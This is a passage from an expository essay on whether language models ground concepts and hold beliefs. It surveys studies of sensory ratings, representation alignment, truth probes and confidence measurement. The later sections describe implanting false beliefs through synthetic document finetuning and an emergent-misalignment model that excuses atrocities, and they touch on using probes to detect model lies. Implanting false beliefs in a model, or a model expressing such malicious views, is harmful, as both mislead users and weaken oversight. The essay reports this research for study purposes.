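The models of 2021 were small by current standards, so the finding is an early sign of what text conveys and doesn't set an upper limit. Williams's doubt about whether models use such matches also applies here. But the result suggests that text gives a model some information about how colours compare. When people who see colours write about sunsets, blood and ripening fruit, they leave evidence of which colours look alike.

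### Smell, touch and the use of one's feet

A concept such as "flower" involves more than colour. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 English words on 18 features. Seven features were not directly sensory, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five concerned actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or feet. The ratings came from thousands of people and four models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini).

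The researchers first asked the models how much they experienced things through the senses. One model responded that it had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much humans experience things that way.

GPT-4's ratings of pleasantness correlated at 0.93 with people's. The models did worse on the senses and generally worst on bodily action. Xu and colleagues also counted how often a model agreed with individual people no less than people agree with one another. This happened in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory features, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on action. All six cases on the senses and action came from GPT-4.

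GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that the correlation between the models' and people's ratings of visual experience rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. The published version found that the models trained on images did better mainly on features associated with vision, such as how easy something is to imagine. A feature's link to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 26 per cent between PaLM and Gemini.

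It is hard to tell whether pictures taught the models something that text had not, because the companies changed much more than the training images from one model to the next and published few details. Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, and report that it performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further evidence that models struggle with sensory features. The result also suggests that a better text-only model can match one trained on images, which makes it less likely that images explain GPT-4's gains.

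In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its ratings of visual experience correlated at −0.08 with people's, worse than GPT-3.5's. Training on images evidently doesn't guarantee human-like judgements about sight.

Wu and colleagues then trained GPT-4o mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its ratings now had a correlation above 0.8 with people's on seven of the 11 sensory and motor features. For "shouter", it learned to rate hearing and mouth movements highly. A version trained on ratings of Dutch words also improved on English ones, even in its ratings of bodily action, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

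Training on a few thousand ratings can't give a model a body, so the simplest explanation for its improvement is that it already had most of the information, for instance that people shout with their mouths, and learned to express it on a rating scale. However, training the model to answer questions about the same features hardly improved its ratings. The model may have learned a narrow skill, but the result also shows how much the scores depend on the form of the task. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from text.

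The gap may extend beyond sensory features. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments from cognitive science in which people list the properties of a concept. It reports a large and consistent difference between people and 21 models in how they connect abstract concepts to experience. Yet it also reports that Google's Gemma models contain internal features related to bodily, emotional and social experience. A model may therefore have such information without using it as people do when they think about abstract concepts such as justice.

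The rating studies test knowledge about human experience, which is different from having the experience. "People experience thunder mainly by hearing" is a fact about people, and someone deaf from birth can know it. A model that gets this wrong has a gap in its knowledge, like a blind person who thinks hippos have fur. But a model could get every rating right without ever having experienced anything.

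### Do text and pictures lead to the same map?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, whether they learn from text or images. They argue that photographs and sentences are both effects of the same world, so a network that models either one well has to capture much of the same structure.

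To test this, they used about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, one can find the ten captions that a language model places nearest to that caption and the ten pictures that a vision model places nearest to that picture. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

overlap = (number of pairs on both lists) / 10

If a picture of a lighthouse and its caption share four of their ten neighbours, the overlap is 0.4. Better language models had higher average overlap with vision models, though neither kind had learned from the other's data. The highest average was about 0.16, or fewer than two matching neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a major difference.

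In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues went further with text models, many of which turn a whole passage into a single vector. Different models give the same passage quite different vectors. The researchers trained a network to translate one model's vectors into another's without ever showing it two vectors for the same passage. The translations had to resemble typical vectors of the second model, and translating them back had to recover the originals. In the best cases, the network matched thousands of shuffled vectors to the second model's vectors for the same passages. The method also worked, though less well, with CLIP, the network trained to match pictures with captions.

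The permutation argument shows that contrived rival matches always exist. Jha and colleagues' network still found the right match using only the shape of the two collections of vectors, because the structure was rich and the search favoured simple translations. Lewis's appeal to natural properties predicts something similar. But both sets of vectors represented text, and the network didn't match either set with cities or colours themselves. The result shows only that structure can do more to settle a match than the permutation argument might suggest.

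Models could also come to share a geometry if they learned only about writing and photography. People choose what to write about and what to photograph, and they favor some subjects in both, such as lighthouses and weddings. Some of the agreement may reflect those choices. Still, if text and pictures do lead to similar maps, it is harder to claim that the image-trained model's map is about the world while the text-trained model's is only about words.

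### Three things to know about red

A thinker can know how red compares with other colours, refer to red, and know what red looks like. The experiments mainly concern the first. *Consensus Paper* notes that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that the colours form a circle. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also share an odder association. They judged red heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. Text-trained models have some of this knowledge too.

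Someone who knows only the colour circle can't tell which position on it is red. If every colour moved a third of the way round, many of the relations between colours would stay the same. Further facts help, such as that yellow is the lightest of the strong colours and that blood and ripe tomatoes are red. A thinker who knows enough of these facts can identify red as the colour of blood and ripe tomatoes, but only if they can think about those things.

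Referring to red requires less knowledge than this. When a blind man asks a shop assistant for a red shirt, he refers to red, and if she hands him a green one, he hasn't got what he asked for. He refers to red even if he knows almost nothing about how it relates to other colours, because he uses the word as his community does. On Chalmers's view, a thinker that had received only text could refer to red in the same way, though with only a partial understanding of the concept.

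Even if text could never teach a model what red looks like, that would not prevent the model from believing that tomatoes are red, or that Canberra is a city. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns a new fact, gains an ability or finds a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. But she already believed that tomatoes are red before she left the room.

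An image reaches a model as numbers, which could also be written out as text. If a text-only model processed those numbers as well as an image-trained model does, it would be odd to say that only the image-trained model could know what red looks like, which is the knowledge Mary lacks in her black-and-white room. Chalmers considers three answers. Neither model may have anything sensory, the text-only model may have it too when it processes a picture written as text, or images may play a different role inside a model that learned from them. He leans tentatively towards the second.

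The third seems at least as plausible. A model that learned from pictures might use the numbers for red to recognise tomatoes and stop signs, while a text-only model might have to work out that a list of numbers represented a picture. The two models would then differ in what they can do, but this would not establish that either knows what red looks like if, as most people assume, knowing this requires having had the experience.

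## Whether a language model has internal states that work as beliefs

A text-only model may well carry the information that tomatoes are red and that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and on several accounts of content its internal states may be about tomatoes and Canberra. To believe these things, it would also have to take them to be true, and to reason and act accordingly.

We usually learn what people believe by watching what they do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this works badly for language models. If someone chooses between a bet that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow and one that pays a dollar if it snows, you can infer which they think is more likely, but a model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can read and change every number inside a network, which nobody can do with a brain.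 Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to work out what to write.

### Four conditions on a belief-like state

They set four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What the state has to do | An example of a state that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mark mostly true sentences as true, on subjects the model should know about | One that sorts sentences by their length |
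| Coherence | Respect logic and stay the same when a sentence is reworded | One that marks "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital" both as true, because both contain a familiar pair of words |
| Uniformity | Work in the same way on different subjects | One that separates true from false claims about the size of numbers but not about the location of cities |
| Use | Help to determine what the model writes | One that a probe can read, but that has no effect on the output when researchers change it |

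Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on easy questions, so a model can still have false beliefs. Davidson's interpreter similarly starts by assuming that a speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and leaves harder subjects like quantum computing for later. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text, which would allow for a model trained only on propaganda. They decided against this because reasonableness is hard to test and true beliefs better explain why a model performs well.

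Information counts as a belief only if the system uses it, and this condition separates belief from mere information most clearly. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) imagine a man who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what his uncle says, because his uncle is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own bad predictions. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate answers from a network that doesn't use them.

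To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers could find the one that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, push it towards "false", and ask the model what to take for a walk in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the state was probably guiding its advice. But such results are hard to interpret, because what someone does depends on her aims as well as her beliefs. A model trying to inform a user and a model trying to deceive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write quite different things.

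Uniformity has the weakest claim to be a condition on belief itself. A network that kept its beliefs about numbers in one form and its beliefs about cities in another would be harder for us to read, but it is not obvious that it would believe any less. Herrmann and Levinstein more or less accept this. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and say that a network that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of truth.

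### The first truth probes

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using a language model's internal states. The training sentences were labelled statements on subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They tested each probe on a subject it had not been trained on, and it usually did well. This seemed to show that the model had some general way of representing truth.

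Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30B, a text-only model from Meta, and also tested the probes on negated sentences. On a set of scientific facts that included "The earth orbits the sun", their probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. (A probe that ignored "not" would have scored a little under 20 per cent.) Further training on the original facts and on negated sentences about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had found something that matched truth in simple positive sentences but often failed to match it when those sentences were negated.

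They suspected that better data would fix this failure but leave a deeper one. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences they already know to be true or false. Nearly all the true ones are also widely believed, easy to check online and found in textbooks, so a probe could detect any of these properties instead of truth and score just as well. Nobody can confidently label the sentences that would distinguish truth from these other properties, such as "We are morally responsible for our choices".

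Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a way round the need for labels in 2022. Their method takes pairs consisting of a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to give each a number between 0 and 1. The training penalises the probe by

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every sentence, which would also make the first term zero. A probe that gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" 0.9 and its negation 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas a probe that gives both 0.5 gets 0.25. The formula does not depend on whether Canberra is the capital. The researchers hoped that a network would have few internal features that flip so neatly between a sentence and its negation, and that truth would be the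 most prominent.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracy of over 80 per cent in many cases, and their probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. But when Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations, the probes achieved a very low penalty and an accuracy of only 50 to 57 per cent. The probes had learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations of the two groups of sentences to have the same average and spread. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but it didn't work on these sentences.

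It is easy to see why the formula allows this. A probe that outputs 1 for every positive sentence and 0 for every negated one has a penalty of exactly zero. So does a probe that outputs 1 for whichever sentence in the pair most people believe, provided that they believe one or the other. So does one that detects falsehood, since swapping all the ones and zeros changes nothing, and this is why the lowest possible accuracy counts as 50 per cent. In general, the first term asks only that p behave like a probability, and for any claim A whatever,

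P(A) + P(not A) = 1

A could be "Canberra is the capital", "Canberra is the capital and most people think so", or "informed writers call Canberra the capital". Teleosemanticists already had trouble ruling out the third option for a model that has only been pretrained. Coherence alone can't rule it out either, because what informed writers say is fairly coherent.

Levinstein and Herrmann thought that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, since keeping track of what is true can help a network predict text. They didn't conclude that models lack beliefs.

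### Later evidence on the four conditions

More recent work explains part of the failure with negation. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a finding by Bürger and colleagues that networks have two directions in their activations that separate true statements from false ones. The first does so whether or not the statements contain a negation, and it carries over to new statements and subjects. The second reverses for negated sentences. A probe trained only on sentences without negation cannot distinguish the two directions and will probably use a mixture of both, which would produce the kind of collapse that Levinstein and Herrmann saw.

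In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four conditions. They trained linear probes on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and changing the activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed what the models did. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Individual heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing beliefs to models on some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism, which defines a belief by what it does.

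If the older probes' incoherence showed that they had failed to detect truth, then only moderate coherence is more than a minor flaw.

People's beliefs are also only moderately coherent, so the kind of incoherence a model shows matters. People make mistakes with long combinations of "and" and "or" too, but a model that accepts both a plain sentence and its denial is unlike them.

Some of the best evidence on whether a model uses such states comes from models that give a wrong answer to a factual question and then retract it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that a probe for belief classified the answers that models stood by as correct and those they retracted as incorrect, even where this didn't match the facts. When the researchers pushed the activations towards "incorrect", the models retracted far more often, and pushing them the other way suppressed retraction. The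 push towards "incorrect" also made a model more likely to continue past its answer and add something that could check it, such as the birthplace of the person it had named. This behaviour looks a good deal like doubt. The finding also helps with the worry that probes detect only what is true or widely believed, because the state matched what the model did next even when it didn't match the facts.

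Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world, since the models' states carry information about it, affect their output, support reasoning, share the structure of what they represent and result from a process of selection. But they think that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. A model's output would have to be consistent enough that the best explanation is that the model is pursuing a goal. They find the way models play games suggestive of such dispositions, but the evidence as a whole inconclusive. This seems fair for chatbots. Their conclusion about representation is somewhat too confident, given the disputes over whether models represent the world or only text, because a state can meet most of those conditions and still be about what people write.

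### Facts implanted by training

If a model believes only true and widely known things, it is hard to tell its beliefs from the truth. One way to separate the two is to give the model a false belief, using a technique called synthetic document finetuning. To make a model believe that Australia moved its capital to Perth in 2020, for example, researchers could have another model write thousands of news reports, travel guides and encyclopedia entries that refer to the move as an established fact, then train the first model on them.

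In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues developed a way to measure how deep such a belief goes. They asked whether the model uses the implanted fact in related reasoning, whether it stands by the fact when challenged, and whether probes classify the fact the same way as the model's ordinary knowledge. In the Perth example, a model that holds the belief deeply should say that a senator from Sydney now has a flight of several hours to work, and shouldn't give way when a user says that this can't be right. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) summarises the results as showing that training could implant beliefs that behaved much like genuine knowledge, but that beliefs that contradicted basic facts about the world remained brittle.

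That pattern is roughly what one would expect of beliefs. A well-read person might accept from a few consistent sources that a distant country had moved its capital, but would resist the claim that objects fall upwards, because it conflicts with too much else that she believes. A system that stored each sentence separately should absorb both claims equally easily.

A smaller experiment found that an implanted belief doesn't always change the right other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compares two models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. In the smaller model, related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs shifted too. The larger model kept unrelated beliefs more stable but didn't always update the related ones. Neither model behaves like an ideal reasoner, but people don't either. Someone who hears that a shop has closed may still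 plan to buy bread there.

### Measuring how confident a model is

Belief also comes in degrees, and researchers often report how confident a model is. They mainly measure this by asking the model to rate its confidence as a number, asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer, or reading the probability that the network gives to an answer.

In *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models*, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that scientists who say a model is 80 per cent confident mean it literally. They also argue that it is plausible, though not established, that models have degrees of confidence. But they warn that the methods scientists use to measure confidence may not track it. If so, most published figures could be wrong even if models do have degrees of confidence.

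The second method shows how this could happen. Developers can make a model's choice of words more or less varied by setting a "temperature", T. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that a network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2. At a temperature of 1 it will answer "Canberra" 80 per cent of the time, at 0.5 about 94 per cent, and at 2 about 67 per cent. Nothing inside the network has changed, so these percentages can't all be its degree of confidence. The third method avoids this problem but measures the probability of particular words, and the same answer can be worded in many ways.

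Asking a model for a number relies on the model being able to report its own states. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of invented options that differed in several graded respects, then compared what the models said had mattered most with what their choices revealed. The models had only limited access to what drove their choices. But Smolin and Wilder's best models gave numerical reports that predicted their decisions well, so a report can be useful even if the model doesn't produce it by examining itself.

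Economists get people to report their confidence honestly by paying them according to a rule that rewards accuracy. Under one such rule, someone who reports a confidence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A woman who is 70 per cent confident can expect 79 cents for reporting 70 per cent and only 70 cents for claiming to be certain. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that such payments give a model no incentive. The penalty used in pretraining also favours honest reports, but it applies to predictions of the next word in a text. A network's output can therefore accurately reflect its estimate of how likely people are to write "Sydney" without showing how likely it takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia.

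Probes might do better if researchers trained them on cases where the chances are known. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest telling a model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, and training the probe to output 0.4 for the sentence "The ball drawn is purple". The probe of Burns and colleagues can't measure confidence, because its training penalty always pushes its outputs towards 0 or 1. Scores of 0.99 and 0.01 for a pair of sentences get a smaller penalty than 0.6 and 0.4, however unsure the network may be.

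### Whether looking inside is enough

In a 2025 essay, Chalmers proposed "propositional interpretability", which means explaining what an AI system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting the window to be open. His ideal is a "thought log", a running record of everything the system believes, wants and considers likely. This would go much further than single probes, and after examining probes and other current methods, he treated it as a challenge for future research.

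Friedman and Duede doubt that internal methods alone can show whether a model has beliefs. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A builder drawing up a budget may assume that timber will cost as much as it possibly could. She plans on that basis and keeps her figures consistent with it, but she doesn't believe it, and she would drop the assumption if a friend offered her a bet on the price. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across settings, while acceptances change with what is at stake.

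A state of acceptance could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, since it can be accurate, coherent and present across many subjects, and it guides action. Friedman and Duede conclude that a probe trained on a list of true and false sentences is too crude to tell acceptance from belief. To distinguish them, researchers have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes and watch how the model's behaviour changes. Friedman and Duede take this idea from neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody can understand the brain without carefully studying behaviour.

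This is a good objection to the way researchers have usually used probes, on isolated sentences with nothing at stake, but it is less effective against probes in general. A researcher can vary the stakes while reading the activations. If the model keeps asserting a claim after the internal state that marks it as true disappears, the researcher has learned something from the probe that could not be learned from behaviour alone. Role-play is a natural test, since an actor says many things that he doesn't believe and, once the play is over, doesn't accept in Bratman's sense.

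### A model that plays Darwin

A language model that is told to be Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny all knowledge of DNA and assert that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists later concluded doesn't exist. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether this changes what the model represents as true or only what it says. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, a text-only model, and used 15 characters, ten historical figures and five typical people of some period. For each character they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as the one about the aether, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth.

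They gave the model its character in several ways. The lightest were a prompt describing the person and a list of up to 32 biographical questions and answers. They also trained some copies of the model on 300 answers written in character. They trained others with a more thorough method called Open Character Training, which starts from a written description of the character's outlook and ends with the model describing itself as that person. For comparison, they used emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, leads a model to express malicious views on different subjects.

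They then used a truth probe to score each statement on a scale where 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. To see whether the model would stand by a claim, they presented the claim as something the model had said and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from it.

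| How the researchers trained the model | Change in truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers was a convincing Darwin in conversation, but its truth scores for claims about the aether hardly rose. A prompt or a list of biographical facts also left the truth scores largely unchanged. When challenged about the aether, the trained model stayed in character and backed down. Sturgeon and colleagues quote it as saying, "I confess I am no physicist", and report that it added that it should not have spoken with such certainty.

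The real Darwin might have said the same, so one such retreat is weak evidence that the model disbelieved the claim. Comparing different kinds of statement gives stronger evidence. Models trained in this way stood by 65 per cent of the true statements that their characters would have believed, 14 per cent of the false ones the characters would have believed, and 0.5 per cent of the false ones the characters would have rejected. Playing the part had some effect, but the truth of a statement mattered far more than whether the character would have believed it. The probe's results also loosely matched the models' behaviour on particular statements. The models stood by about 7 per cent of claims whose truth score was well below average and 27 per cent of those whose score was well above it.

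Open Character Training had a deeper effect. The model defended its character's errors most of the time and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, but the truth scores shifted only partially.

The figures for emergent misalignment are harder to interpret because they concern different statements. The rise of 0.28 was for claims that denied or excused historical atrocities, such as the claim that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities was perfectly reasonable. Such claims are partly value judgements, so a higher score could mean that the model approves of what they describe as well as that it takes them to be true. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. After the lighter training, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, but the training accounted for only 0.05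 of that. The original model already placed them well above ordinary falsehoods, perhaps because respectable people once wrote them down.

Despite these doubts, the experiment partly answers Friedman and Duede. The lighter forms of role-play changed what the model asserted throughout a conversation but barely changed the probe's reading, so the probe was not simply detecting what the model would say.

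### The network, the character or the conversation

If a model playing Darwin says that light travels through the aether, it is unclear who, if anyone, believes it. The believer could be the network, whose weights stay the same whichever character it plays. It could also be the character, or the particular run of the model that produces the conversation.

The results of light role-play support the view that the network is what holds the beliefs. One set of weights seems to supply much the same marks of truth whether the model speaks as Darwin or as an assistant, and mostly the speech changes. The network can still hold beliefs when it is only a file that nobody is using, just as a sleeping person still believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The deeper training is also consistent with this view, because it alters the weights. But the network can't hold anything it learns from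 a user. If a woman tells a chatbot that her sister has moved to Canberra, it may reason from this for an hour, but the weights don't record it, so it won't be available in another conversation with the same network.

Chalmers gives a related reason to think that we don't talk to the network. One network can take part in thousands of conversations at once, and it may treat the user as a doctor in one and as a child in another. We don't talk to a particular machine either, since a company may send successive messages in one conversation to different computers. He finds it more plausible that we talk to something that persists through a conversation, and he attributes quasi-beliefs to it. He also distinguishes merely playing a role from realising it, and he thinks a system may realise a character that training has built in deeply enough.

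A fictionalist about characters would say that nobody believes in the aether here. On this view, "Darwin believes in the aether" is true in the story that the model and the user are telling, just as "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in Conan Doyle's stories. Shanahan and colleagues recommended in 2023 that we think of chatbots in terms of role-play to avoid reading human attitudes into them. This fits the lightly trained Darwin well. It is harder to apply to the assistant that people normally talk to. According to the "persona selection model" that Marks and colleagues set out in 2026, the assistant is also a character, which the network adopts because pretraining has taught it to write as whichever writer suits the context. But when the assistant says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, its statement matches what the network marks as true, and that mark affects what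 the network writes. Such a match is usual, so even if the assistant is a character, we can attribute the belief to the network.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that questions about representation primarily concern the network, while questions about dispositions to act concern the chatbot built on it. Belief needs both representation and dispositions to act, so the natural holder of the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia would be the network as it runs in a conversation. Its lasting beliefs would come from the weights, and its passing ones from what the user has said. The same network could supply the same lasting belief to thousands of conversations.

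This answer also explains why it matters how a character came about. When a model is prompted to play Darwin, its network still marks the aether as false, so it is reasonable to say that the system doesn't believe what it says. Thorough character training changes the network itself, so no unaltered network remains underneath the character. Sturgeon and colleagues draw a practical lesson from this for anyone who wants to detect lies by comparing a model's statements with a fixed record of its beliefs. A model that contradicts itself across settings may be lying or acting, but if training has changed its weights in between, its beliefs may also have changed.
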